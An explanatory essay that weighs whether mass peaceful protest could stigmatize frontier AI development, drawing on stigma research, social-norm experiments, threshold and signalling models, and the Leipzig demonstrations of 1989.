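# Whether peaceful mass protest can build stigma against AI development: the argument and the evidence from other movements

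## The argument in five steps, and what stigma means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. Some of their critics want it to stop, at least for a while. They usually call for a pause, meaning an international halt to training more capable systems, conditional on others joining. Their reasons range from lost jobs to the fear that an AI system far more able than people would escape human control and kill everyone. Their methods include lobbying, open letters and street protest.

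Most campaigners hope that a protest will win headlines, recruits or votes. Some hope for more. If enough ordinary people march peacefully against frontier AI, building it might become shameful, as working for a cigarette company is in some circles, and the talent and money would drift elsewhere. Spelled out, that hope is a chain of five steps:

1. A large, peaceful protest shows that many ordinary people object to frontier AI.
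2. People who see or hear of it revise their view of what others approve of.
3. Disapproval hardens into stigma on building frontier AI.
4. Stigma costs developers workers, investors and political support.
5. Dangerous AI development slows overall, and does not simply move to another firm or country.

Each step can fail even when the ones before it succeed. A protest can draw a large crowd without changing what anyone thinks their neighbours believe, and a widely disliked industry can go on hiring. An argument that needs all five steps is also less likely to hold than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that each step had a 70% chance of holding once the previous ones had held. All five would then hold about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). In reality, steps can hold partly, and a partial stigma could still hinder developers, so the calculation only shows why the argument shouldn't be judged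 by its most plausible step.

The argument combines two lines of thought, and the proponents of each would probably not endorse the other's version. Steps 3 to 5 come mainly from Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who expects a moral backlash against AI. Steps 1 and 2 are closer to the views of the campaign group PauseAI, which wants large protests for a different purpose.

### Miller's backlash

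In May 2023 Miller entered an essay in a contest on the future of AI run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The question was how likely it was that anyone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do any intellectual work a person can do) by 2043. Miller thought forecasters treated this as a matter of technical difficulty and assumed that talent and money would keep arriving. He disputed that assumption, arguing that researchers and investors are social animals and that a public that came to see AI as evil could drive them away.

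Miller expects this to begin with provocations, with marches playing almost no part. One provocation is unemployment, especially among lawyers, accountants, programmers and other educated people who would have the time and skills to organize. Another is sex, such as deepfake pornography or chatbots that imitate the voice and manner of someone's ex-lover. A third is violence, such as hacked cars or assassination drones that recognize faces. Two centuries of fiction since *Frankenstein* have already primed the public, so a scandal only has to connect an old fear to a current product.

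Stigma would then put pressure on the industry in several ways, starting with talent. Miller notes that researchers in long-controversial fields such as behaviour genetics have learned to withstand hostility, while AI researchers, who are used to prestige, have not. They could also leave for other well-paid software work. Investors would follow. Miller argues that disgust spreads by contact, so stigma against a small AI laboratory would taint the large company that owns it, and the owner would have to sell the laboratory, close it or accept a fall in its own share price. Chip suppliers, cloud providers, banks and landlords would back away for the same reason. Legal restrictions would come last and would be easier to pass by then. Miller cites chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s as cases where public revulsion made a ban easy to agree, and cannabis in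 the United States as the reverse case, where prohibition broke down as the stigma faded.

In 2023 Miller presented all this as a prediction and took no position on whether a backlash would be good. About two years later, in forum posts, he called for people to denounce and ostracize those who lead, staff, fund or defend the effort to build AGI, and then to offer a way back to any who quit and blow the whistle. He has consistently ruled out violence, which he thinks would forfeit the moral high ground that stigma needs.

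The evidence for this is mostly analogy, plus a claim that people evolved to shun wrongdoers because shunning works. An obvious difficulty is that AI is far more profitable than cloning ever was. Miller replies that stigma changes what people believe about benefits as well as harms, so a public that had turned against AGI would stop believing in its promised benefits. That is possible, but it would work better on voters than on engineers or investors who can see the returns directly. Miller considers it an open question whether instincts that served small groups can be organized across billions of people.

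### PauseAI's constituency

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is a federation of mostly volunteer groups in more than 15 countries. (PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership.) *Theory of Change*, a page on PauseAI's website, describes two ways a pause could happen. Governments could sign a treaty, as they did on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Or a halt could start in the supply chain, because Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. The page presents protests as a way to raise awareness, win support and bring in members, and does not mention stigma.

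*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026) gives a fuller account. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive. The paper describes an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, mostly believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean a fight with an industry her government is courting, and no voter has ever raised the subject with her. The paper then supposes that constituents have been writing to her about it for six months, so that she has enough political support to act on the same briefing. The story has a basis in fact. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group and asked for more public support.

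Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians notice a movement when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They describe PauseAI's protests, which they deliberately keep mainstream in tone, as signals of how large and serious a constituency is. They do not expect the constituency to win a pause alone. A treaty would also need agreement among experts, a detailed technical framework for enforcing it, and probably a trigger event, a sudden and widely reported accident or scandal that an organized movement could turn into political action.

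*one year of pauseai uk* sketches an extreme version, in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster. The prime minister has to respond, and commits to opening negotiations for a global pause. Starting from the 300 people who marched in London in early 2026, reaching a million would take nearly twelve doublings, or just under seven years. In this scenario the march influences the prime minister directly, without any engineers resigning in shame or investors selling.

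So the constituency route can succeed without any stigma. Parliaments could vote for a pause while AI researchers remained admired, well paid and socially accepted. Evidence that marches shift votes therefore supports PauseAI's theory, but by itself it isn't evidence for or against step 3. Stigma could also take hold without legislation, and an industry could lose its best recruits to embarrassment in a country that never passed a law.

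The two routes overlap at step 2. Da Rui and Fournes think much of the worry about AI stays private because people assume that few others share it. They compare the problem to choosing a restaurant for a date. A packed, mediocre restaurant is a safer choice than an empty one because, if dinner disappoints, the person who chose it shares the blame with the crowd. Similarly, once a visible movement shows serious people voicing their worry, it becomes safer for others to do so, and the movement can hope to "reshape norms", as Da Rui and Fournes put it.

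A social norm is a rule people follow because they believe that others follow it and expect them to. The norm in the restaurant story makes it respectable for worried people to speak up, which removes a mild stigma from critics of AI. Stigmatizing the people who build AI is a different goal, and parts of PauseAI's strategy conflict with it. Da Rui and Fournes want distance from general anti-AI feeling, which they regard as inflammatory and occasionally violent. But Miller's backlash depends on that feeling, because it draws on people's anger about jobs, pornography and killings, regardless of their views on superintelligence.

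Miller argues that human cloning was easy to ban because people had come to find it morally repellent. Da Rui and Fournes cite the moratorium on cloning as one that governments reached without a strong political constituency, but add that AI will need such a constituency because it has much more money and power behind it. Both may be right, in which case moral revulsion and organized voters can partly substitute for each other, and a campaign with little of one needs more of the other.

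### What stigma is

The modern use of the word goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1963 book *Stigma*. Goffman took up a Greek term for a sign cut or burned into the body to show that its bearer was a slave, a criminal or a traitor. He defined stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", one that makes other people see a whole and usual person as tainted. But an attribute discredits someone, he added, only when it conflicts with what others expect. Some jobs lead people to hide that they never went to college, while in others the few graduates hide that they did. Likewise, saying "I train frontier models" can be a boast or a confession, depending on who is listening.

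Goffman also distinguished supporting a norm from being expected to live up to it. A businessman may hold firm views on how monks should behave without thinking he should live like one, and nobody thinks less of him for it. Stigma arises only where everyone expects the people in a category to meet the standard themselves. This condition is hard for step 3 to meet, because the public would have to believe that AI developers in particular are bound not to build such systems. For shame to follow, many developers would have to believe it too. Goffman allowed for people who bear a stigma but are untouched by it, because by their own beliefs they are normal and everybody else is at fault. A researcher whose friends all work in AI, and who thinks the work will cure diseases, could easily be one of them.

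Later writers found the concept too loose and too focused on the individual. In response, Link and Phelan's *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001) broke it into components that must occur together, which *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* lists in order. People pick out a difference and label it, link the label to undesirable traits, and place the labelled people in a separate category, "them" as against "us". The labelled people then lose status, suffer discrimination, and end up worse off. For frontier AI, people might start saying "AGI developer" where they used to say "software engineer", stereotype AGI developers as reckless and arrogant, come to see them as a different sort of person, and then withdraw a job offer or let a friendship end. Polls can detect the stereotype, but only the resulting losses show that a stigma exists.

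In Link and Phelan's definition, unlike in casual use, stigma also requires power. The people who apply a label must be able to make it have consequences for those labelled. This is a problem for a campaign against rich companies, because protesters have little power over a very highly paid researcher. The researcher's family and peers, the universities that train recruits, investment funds and governments do have some power, so a protest would have to influence the researcher through them.

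The word then came to be used of things as well as people. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999) traces the idea to a 1995 article by Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Paul Slovic on "technological stigma", the shunning of technologies, places and products that people see as unduly dangerous. The standard example is the Alar scare of 1989. After a CBS television programme reported that Alar, a chemical many apple growers used, could cause cancer, millions of Americans stopped buying apples. According to *Stigma Happens* (Slovic, Flynn and Gregory, 1994), wholesale prices fell by about a third and growers lost over $100 million, roughly a tenth of a year's revenue. The growers soon stopped using Alar.

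*Coping with Stigma*, an earlier draft by Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), traces such a taint to emotionally charged images. Researchers measured these by asking people what came to mind when they thought of a city, having them rate each image as good or bad, and adding up the ratings. One respondent's images gave San Diego ("good beaches", "zoo") a score of +10 and Los Angeles ("smoggy", "drug place") a score of −9. Scores like these predicted where people said they would like to live and work and, in one study, where they went on holiday over the next 18 months. Asked about a store for nuclear waste, people answered with words such as "death" and "pollution". In Kunreuther and Slovic's view, the news media do the most to spread such images, and one firm's mishap can taint a whole industry.

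This research shows that stigma against a technology can form quickly and cost a lot of money, but it supports the five-step argument less than it seems to. Shoppers who avoided apples were protecting their children from cancer, and they could do so without thinking apple growers were immoral. Events and broadcasts started the process, whereas the five-step argument relies on peaceful protest to do so. Shoppers could also avoid the harm themselves by buying other fruit, but nobody can avoid the dangers that worry PauseAI by choosing another product.

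Research on companies comes closer to what step 3 needs. In 2009, Devers, Dewett and colleagues, in *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, defined the stigma of an organization as a label that makes a particular group of stakeholders see in it a "fundamental, deep-seated flaw". Unlike a bad reputation, which is a judgment of one firm, the label also makes them see the organization as just another member of a discredited group. A laboratory could be stigmatized among schoolteachers in Leeds but not among computer science students at Stanford. Devers and colleagues think stigma starts when the audience concludes that the firm's values conflict with its own, and they treat strong feeling, such as disgust or fear, as an essential part of it.

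Stigma can also attach to a whole category of firms, such as tobacco or arms makers. *Stigma beyond levels* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 239 articles on stigma and found only 24 about industries, against 138 about individuals, so the theory is least developed for the kind of stigma the argument about AI relies on most. Drawing on earlier work, the review distinguishes event stigma, which follows an episode such as an industrial accident, from core stigma, which attaches to what an organization is and does. A company can apologize for an event, fix the fault and wait for the stigma to fade. Miller's triggers are mostly events, such as a perverse chatbot or a hacked drone, but step 3 requires core stigma, the feeling that building frontier AI is wrong even when nothing has gone wrong.

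The steps may also happen in a different order. An account from Cambridge Judge Business School divides stigmatization into labelling, when an audience marks an organization as violating accepted norms, and enactment, when the audience acts on that label, for example through media campaigns and protest movements. If labelling usually comes first, a big march is often a sign that the marchers already hold the stigma, and observers who see shame follow a protest may be crediting the protest with a stigma that existed before it. The five-step argument requires the protest to spread the label to people who did not already hold it.

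As a working definition, stigma is a discrediting mark that leads others to avoid or devalue the person or thing that carries it, which goes further than mere disagreement.

### What it is easily confused with

Disapproval is the concept closest to stigma, and confusing the two is the most common error. Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies are moving too fast disapproves of them, but if the same person is proud when a daughter gets a job at one, there is no stigma. A firm can also belong to a stigmatized category without drawing public disapproval. *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, the abstract of a talk on the arms industry between 1996 and 2007, defines disapproval as the negative evaluations that people publicly convey about a firm, and treats membership of a stigmatized category as a separate fact that may or may not lead to them.

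Fear of a risk is also different from stigma. People know that chainsaws and motorways are dangerous but think no worse of those who make them. According to *The Affect Heuristic* (2001), the difference is that people shun a stigmatized thing partly because something that was or should have been good now seems spoiled. By that standard, a public that fears AI the way it fears earthquakes has not begun to stigmatize it. Fear can contribute to stigma, as Miller expects it to, but only once people have someone to blame.

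A legal ban works through courts and penalties, and people can obey it without feeling any revulsion. Governments banned CFCs without anyone having to shun refrigerator makers. Tobacco is the opposite case, legal almost everywhere but disreputable in many places. Miller thinks bans and stigma reinforce each other, because neighbours who find an activity evil will report it, so the state doesn't have to search for it. That may be true of activities that neighbours can see, but large models are trained inside fenced data centres, out of their sight.

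A taboo is stronger than a stigma because it prohibits an act so completely that people treat it as unthinkable and do not weigh its costs and benefits. *What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) used 22 scenarios to look for choices so repugnant that people refuse to make them, as opposed to choices that are merely hard or confusing. A rough test for a taboo is whether money can overcome the objection. Some people will accept the social disapproval of working for a stigmatized employer in return for higher pay, but if the work is taboo, they will find the offer itself insulting. This distinction matters at step 4 because AI developers have a great deal of money and might overcome a stigma by raising wages, whereas a taboo would leave them unable to hire anyone.

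### What stigma can attach to

"Stigmatizing AI" could mean stigmatizing any of several targets. In *The Stigma Turbine*, a framework for stigma in markets, the possible targets include consumers, companies, employees, stockholders, products and services. For frontier AI, the likely targets differ considerably in how people would avoid them and what a developer would lose as a result.

| Target | What avoidance looks like | What the developer loses |
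|---|---|---|
| A use, such as deepfake pornography | People refuse that use and shun those who go in for it | Very little, since other uses carry on |
| A product, such as one company's chatbot | Customers cancel, or hide that they use it | Revenue, often to a rival |
| A firm | Graduates, universities and banks decline to deal with it | Staff, capital and partners |
| An executive | Politicians avoid photographs and hosts stop inviting | Access and influence, until the board finds a replacement |
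| A rank-and-file worker | Friends and family object, and later employers hesitate | Recruits and experienced staff |

Miller aims at the bottom rows. He argues that people judge people, and that a movement sounds insincere if it says a company is gambling with everyone's children but will not call its staff reckless. Others who share his fears have disagreed about where to aim. Some would condemn the work and the company's goal but not call an employee evil, arguing that a person under attack stops listening and finds it harder to change course. Some want to stigmatize those responsible for building AGI, not everyone associated with AI. Miller has largely agreed, and says makers of self-driving cars are not his target. It is less clear whether a disgusted public would respect that distinction, since by his own account disgust spreads by contact.

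Research on stigma gives some reason to think AI workers are unusually exposed to it. Devers and colleagues report that people pity those whose stigma seems beyond their control and blame those who seem to have chosen it. AI researchers have chosen their jobs, so people would readily blame them, but they could escape the blame by quitting, which is what a campaign that wants them to leave is after. Stigmatizing executives would help such a campaign less. They can leave too, but they have more invested and more admirers, and a company can replace a disgraced chief executive and keep training the same model.

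### Two hard cases

Is a product stigmatized if people condemn it but keep using it? Millions might say that a chatbot should never have been built and still open it every morning.

Researchers have disagreed about a similar question involving nuclear facilities. Metz pointed out that Americans told pollsters they wanted to live far from these facilities but went on living near them, and concluded that the supposed stigma had no effect on behaviour. Slovic and colleagues replied that people are not always free to act on their preferences. Millions live in polluted, crime-ridden cities without liking crime or pollution, and about 80% of the population of the contiguous United States lived within 100 miles of a reactor, so there were few places to move to. The reply is fair, but if a lack of alternatives can explain every failure to avoid something, no behaviour could ever count as evidence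 against a stigma.

Stigma is easier to detect where people can easily avoid the product. Shoppers could easily give up apples, and they did so within weeks. Leaving Gmail or Windows is much harder, and Miller concedes that hundreds of millions of people will not do it, which is one reason he prefers pressure on developers to boycotts. Daily use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of whether it is stigmatized. Better evidence of stigma would be users who hide the habit from colleagues, who switch as soon as an equally good rival without the stigma appears, or who would be sorry to see a son or daughter work for the chatbot's maker. If none of these signs appear, the public disapproves of the product but does not stigmatize it.

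The maker may still be stigmatized. Goffman's businessman holds monks to strict standards that he doesn't apply to himself, and a customer can likewise sincerely believe that companies must not build such systems without feeling bound by any rule about using them. This has partly happened with cigarettes, and *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions* notes that critics of sugar, genetically modified food and fossil fuels now often compare them to tobacco. An AI company in that position would keep its revenue but find recruiting harder, so step 4 would be half true.

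The other hard case is a weapon whose use people condemn while they respect its builders. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Many people regard using one as close to unthinkable, yet a physicist at a weapons laboratory can be highly respected in the local community. This fits the definitions above, because the taboo is on using the weapon and the builders carry no stigma. Perhaps that is because their neighbours think the weapon exists so that nobody will use it.

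Conventional arms makers are a less clear example, because researchers do class their industry as stigmatized. But Vergne (2012) found that a company does not automatically meet with disapproval for belonging to that category. Firms that also operate in other categories draw attention away from the stigma, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of arms makers with a civil aviation business. Applying this finding to AI is a guess, but it suggests that Google and Microsoft, which also have search engines and office software, would be harder to stigmatize than OpenAI or Anthropic, which are known for little besides AI.

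The weapon case is relevant because a campaign to pause AI development would have to stigmatize the training of larger systems, not only particular uses of AI. Revulsion at uses such as cloning a child's voice to defraud the parents, or letting software decide whom to kill, could grow as strong as the feeling against nuclear war. AI companies could share that revulsion, sign pledges against those uses, and keep training larger systems without damage to their reputations.

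## How a crowd can change what people think others believe

The first two steps of the argument concern what people believe about each other. A passer-by who sees a march against frontier AI may learn that more people object to it than she had assumed, though she learns little about AI itself because placards carry little evidence. According to step 2, learning that more people object can change how she talks and acts, even if her own opinion of AI stays the same. Social scientists have studied this mechanism for about fifty years, mostly in other settings, such as student drinking, riots and the fall of East Germany.

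### Norms as beliefs about other people

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people may stop following a social norm once they no longer believe that others follow it or expect them to, even if their own preferences haven't changed. For example, a man who wears a tie to work only because he thinks his colleagues expect it will stop once he learns that none of them care.

A norm can therefore rest on pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that few others do. *Engineering social change using social norms* (Prentice and Paluck, 2020) gives the example of a college campus where most students had misgivings about heavy drinking but a strong norm encouraged it. Schroeder and Prentice brought students together to talk about drinking and hear what their peers thought. Excessive drinking fell, especially among the students most open to social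 influence, which suggests that the talks worked by weakening the norm rather than by teaching students about alcohol.

The economist Timur Kuran studied why such mistakes last. People often express a preference in public that differs from their private one, which Kuran called preference falsification. *Modelling social norms*, a review of mathematical models, lists it alongside pluralistic ignorance among the mechanisms that keep unpopular norms stable. The two reinforce each other because people who hide a view make it look less common, which gives others a reason to hide it too. An engineer at an AI company who thinks the work is reckless but praises it over lunch is falsifying a preference. A visible protest could matter a great deal if half the table is doing the same, but if the others sincerely think the work is good, there is no hidden view for it to bring out.

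People have to estimate what others think from limited evidence. *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (Tankard and Paluck, 2016) reports that these estimates rarely match how others behave. It identifies three sources of evidence: the behaviour of individuals, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. A march could supply all three. An observer might recognize her dentist in the crowd, hear a headcount on the evening news, and see a minister respond.

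People's beliefs about what others think can change even when their own opinions don't. The clearest evidence comes from the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision to legalize same-sex marriage nationwide. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July of that year. After the ruling, respondents saw other Americans as more supportive of same-sex marriage than before, but their own opinions did not reliably change. Tankard's explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, is that other commitments, such as religion, keep personal opinions stable.

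This supports the idea behind step 2, but a supreme court ruling carries much more authority than a crowd. The ruling also changed the law for the whole country, which a march doesn't do by itself. Prentice and Paluck describe norms as hypotheses that people keep testing against what they see around them. Someone who watched a march against AI on Saturday may spend Monday among colleagues who cheerfully use chatbots, and conclude that the marchers were unusual. For this reason, Prentice and Paluck think the gains of a protest last only if they turn into new norms.

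It also matters whose behaviour people see. In one school experiment that Prentice and Paluck describe, researchers identified the students who got the most attention from their peers and encouraged those students to oppose conflict publicly. Other students revised their view of what was normal, and the schools recorded less conflict. By analogy, ten well-known AI researchers at a march might influence other AI researchers more than ten thousand strangers would.

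### Why similar crowds can end up very different in size

Even when many people share a view, they may never show it, because protesting is safer and less embarrassing once others have started. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models this problem by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

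Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a radical mob in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does, so a tiny march does not show that few people object. This is a problem for step 1, which relies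 on observers making such inferences.

The general rule fits in one line. Let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r(t)* be the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

*r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*

and the crowd stops growing when *F(r) = r*, that is, when everyone whose threshold has been met is already taking part.

Under this rule, a small difference in spread can also change the outcome for ordinary-looking groups. Suppose the 100 thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 12, the formula predicts that the crowd will stall at about four people. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. The average person is no keener in the second group, but slightly more people have thresholds near zero, and they keep the crowd growing until it is large enough for the majority to join.

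Such small differences probably matter less in real crowds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to them. If people sometimes join on a whim, one of them can fill the gap that stopped Granovetter's second riot. Threshold models have also made accurate predictions in the laboratory. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) used one to correctly predict whether a norm would change in 96% of their experimental societies. When participants could decide how heavily to penalize nonconformity, they set the penalty too high, and norms that harmed the group survived.

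The model assumes that a bigger crowd makes joining more attractive, but someone who hears that 100,000 people are coming may decide that she isn't needed. Turnout could also affect the protest's opponents. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* sets out two conflicting predictions, that a large protest discourages opponents and that it provokes them into organizing.

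### The 25% tipping point

Campaigners sometimes hope that a committed minority can change a norm once the minority reaches a certain size. The best-known test of this is *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Players could see only their own and their partner's choices, but every group soon settled on one name.

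The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and all five attempts failed, with an average of only 6% of the other players using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

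The 25% figure comes from a small experiment, and Centola and colleagues warn that it is not universal. In their model, the fewer past rounds people remember when they choose a name, the smaller the minority needed to tip the group. Estimates from outside the laboratory vary even more, so they are not much use as a target. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) cites proposed thresholds of 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, but also cases in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off substantial linguistic and social change.

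A naming game may not tell us much about moral norms. The players wanted only to agree on a name for a face, and didn't care whether it was Emma or Sophie. People who build frontier AI have salaries, friendships and sincere beliefs at stake. Centola and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by simulating players with a bias towards the established name, and found that the minority needed to be only slightly larger to change the convention. But a mild bias towards a familiar name is a poor model of the resistance to be expected from people whose careers are at stake.

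The game also mixed players at random, so the confederates kept meeting all the others. AI researchers mostly talk to one another, so even if 25% of a city condemned their work, they might meet almost no objectors from day to day. And the confederates repeated their message in every round, while most marchers march for only an afternoon.

Politics creates a further problem. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a similar game around the 2020 US presidential election, in all-Republican or all-Democrat groups. Players earned money for choosing the same option as their partner. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payments for some randomly chosen players so that switching became their best choice. When the options were the symbols @ and #, the change spread to players whose payments had stayed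 the same, reaching an average of 69% of the maximum possible spread.

The researchers then replaced the symbols with pictures of Trump and Biden looking triumphant, which had no effect on anyone's pay. Before the payments changed, the pictures helped each group agree faster, because Republicans converged on Trump and Democrats on Biden. After the payments changed, switching no longer spread through the groups. Some players switched, others refused, and the disagreement cost them money. If objecting to AI became the mark of one party, stigma might take hold quickly among its supporters and hardly at all among their opponents.

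### What observers learn from the size of a march

Threshold models explain who joins a crowd, while the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's signalling model explains what everyone else learns from it. In her model, each person has some private information about how bad the present situation is and must give something up to protest. People who think things are tolerable stay at home, so turnout reveals information that was previously scattered and hidden.

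Observers learn more when moderates march than when extremists do. They expect known extremists to turn out whatever happens, so they learn almost nothing from seeing them there. Moderates usually stay at home, so their presence suggests that something is seriously wrong. Observers also compare the turnout with what they expected, so a crowd of 5,000 is impressive if people expected 500 but embarrassing if the organizers had promised 50,000.

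In a hypothetical city of a million people, an observer knows that one in every 1,000 people who object to AI will march. If 600 people march, she can infer that about 600,000 object, or 60% of the city. If 200 march, her estimate falls to 20%, so a difference of 400 marchers changes it from a majority to a small minority.

Suppose she also knows that 150 local activists join every march against any big company, so she subtracts them from each count. The march of 600 then has 450 informative marchers, which suggests that 45% of the city objects, no longer a majority. The march of 200 has 50, which suggests that 5% objects.

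In practice, nobody knows what share of objectors will march, and it depends partly on the weather and the length of the organizers' mailing list. If the share could be anything from one in 200 to one in 1,500, a march of 600 could mean that anywhere from 12% to 90% of the city objects, even before she subtracts the activists. Comparisons over time are somewhat safer. If the same group marches again a year later with three times as many people, objection has probably grown, unless the group has become better at getting its supporters out.

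Lohmann applied the model to Leipzig in East Germany. In 1953 the regime had violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people, and the country saw no mass demonstrations for 36 years. Since the early 1980s, a small congregation had met at St Nicholas' Church every Monday to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* Demonstrations followed on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

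Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) traces 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles up to 1991. She argues that the demonstrations made public what many East Germans had privately known about the regime, and that the regime could not survive once this was common knowledge. Later cycles slowly died out because the crowds had little left to reveal.

Her account fits the timing, but so do other explanations. Reform in the Soviet Union had made protest less dangerous, and East Germans were leaving for the West in large numbers. Researchers also disagree about why people marched at all, given that one person rarely makes a difference. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern (1995) argued that people marched because they overestimated their own influence, citing a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents. Lohmann replied that the survey took place a year after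 the protests had succeeded, when anyone would remember having felt influential.

She also showed that people could sensibly march without any such illusion. In her example, a regime falls if at least three out of ten people revolt, and each person privately knows how much revolting would harm them. If everyone expects the others to stay at home, nobody revolts. But the same ten people, facing the same harms, could also settle into a pattern in which each has about a 28% chance of joining, and the regime falls 57% of the time. In a third pattern, each has a chance of under 4%, and the regime almost always survives. The three patterns differ only in what people expect of each other. Opp answered that the model's assumptions were unrealistic and that we can learn more from surveys about what protesters actually thought.

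Leipzig is an extreme case, and a march against AI in a democracy would probably reveal much less. East Germans risked prison or worse by marching, so each marcher sent a strong signal. They also had few other ways to learn what their neighbours thought. An East German institute ran anonymous polls, but Lohmann believes most of the public never heard about them. In a democracy, anyone can read opinion polls on AI, which cover people who would never march. A protest can still show how many people care enough to give up a Saturday, which a poll can't.

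### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

Charles Tilly lists worthiness, unity and commitment, as well as numbers, as signals that protesters send. Marchers show worthiness by looking respectable, for example by dressing soberly or bringing clergy and parents with children. They show unity by making the same demand, and commitment by turning out in the rain or travelling a long way. In Lohmann's terms, worthiness helps show that the crowd includes moderates, and commitment shows that they made a sacrifice to protest. The two can conflict, because people who protest every week in all weathers start to look like the activists whom observers discount.

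Wouters and Walgrave tested Tilly's idea on 269 Belgian politicians in *Demonstrating Power*. They showed the politicians television news reports of a demonstration, varying the four signals between versions. Numbers and unity did the most to bring the politicians closer to the protesters' view. Because Wouters and Walgrave controlled what each politician saw, they could separate the crowd's effect from everything else that makes an issue popular, which is very hard to do with real marches.

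*The Persuasive Power of Protest* (Wouters, 2019), a companion study of ordinary citizens, added diversity to Tilly's list of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Wouters argues that observers are more willing to support a crowd with all five traits because they find the identity it projects attractive.

Diversity and unity are hard to combine in a march against AI. Illustrators worried about their income, parents worried about chatbots and people worried about human extinction would make a large and varied crowd, but they want different things. A march with one demand, such as an international pause, would look more united but attract fewer people. The Belgian results suggest that politicians would notice either disunity or low turnout.

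These experiments are good evidence that the make-up of a crowd affects how people react to it, at least just after they see it on television. They are weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts or what politicians then do. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely when politicians meet protesters or take up the issue within their own party, and notes that few studies have looked at such immediate reactions. The experiments measured support for protesters and their cause, so the results are more relevant to PauseAI's hope of building a constituency than to stigma.

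### Whether small marches do harm

If observers read turnout as a sign of how many people care, a small march could be worse than none. Thirty protesters outside an AI company's office might suggest to passers-by that only thirty people in the city object. Some people who worry about AI criticize the protests held so far for this reason. They fear that the public will first hear the claim that AI is dangerous from what looks like a fringe group, and will then be harder to persuade.

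Organizers usually reply that large protests grow out of small ones. Small events train volunteers, build mailing lists and give newcomers something to join. In Granovetter's terms, they supply the people with very low thresholds, and nobody else would start without them.

Critics dispute whether large protests grow out of small ones. One critic, who had helped with protests against the American internet piracy bill SOPA and against a new railway station in Stuttgart, remembered no long series of small protests before the big ones. The critic thought that heavy media coverage usually comes before a large protest, and that a movement that hasn't grown for many months probably won't. Defenders answered that both campaigns drew on years of earlier organizing, by free-speech groups against SOPA and by environmentalists in Stuttgart. They also pointed out that after the Fukushima nuclear accident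 in 2011, there were mass protests in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, but very little protest in many other countries.

The evidence from Leipzig partly supports both sides. The Monday prayers had kept a small group together for years, and they gave everyone else a place and time to gather. Yet according to Opp, Voss and Gern, no group organized the gathering of thousands on 9 October 1989. Lohmann also cites data on protest waves in Italy and West Germany, where the total number of protests peaked at the same time as the number of unorganized ones. This suggests that the largest waves involve many people whom no organizer recruited, although organized groups may have helped make those waves possible.

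Even if every large movement started small, small protests could still be unlikely to grow, because most small groups may stay small and be forgotten. To settle the argument, someone would need to follow many small protest groups from the beginning and count how many grew. Neither side has produced such a count.

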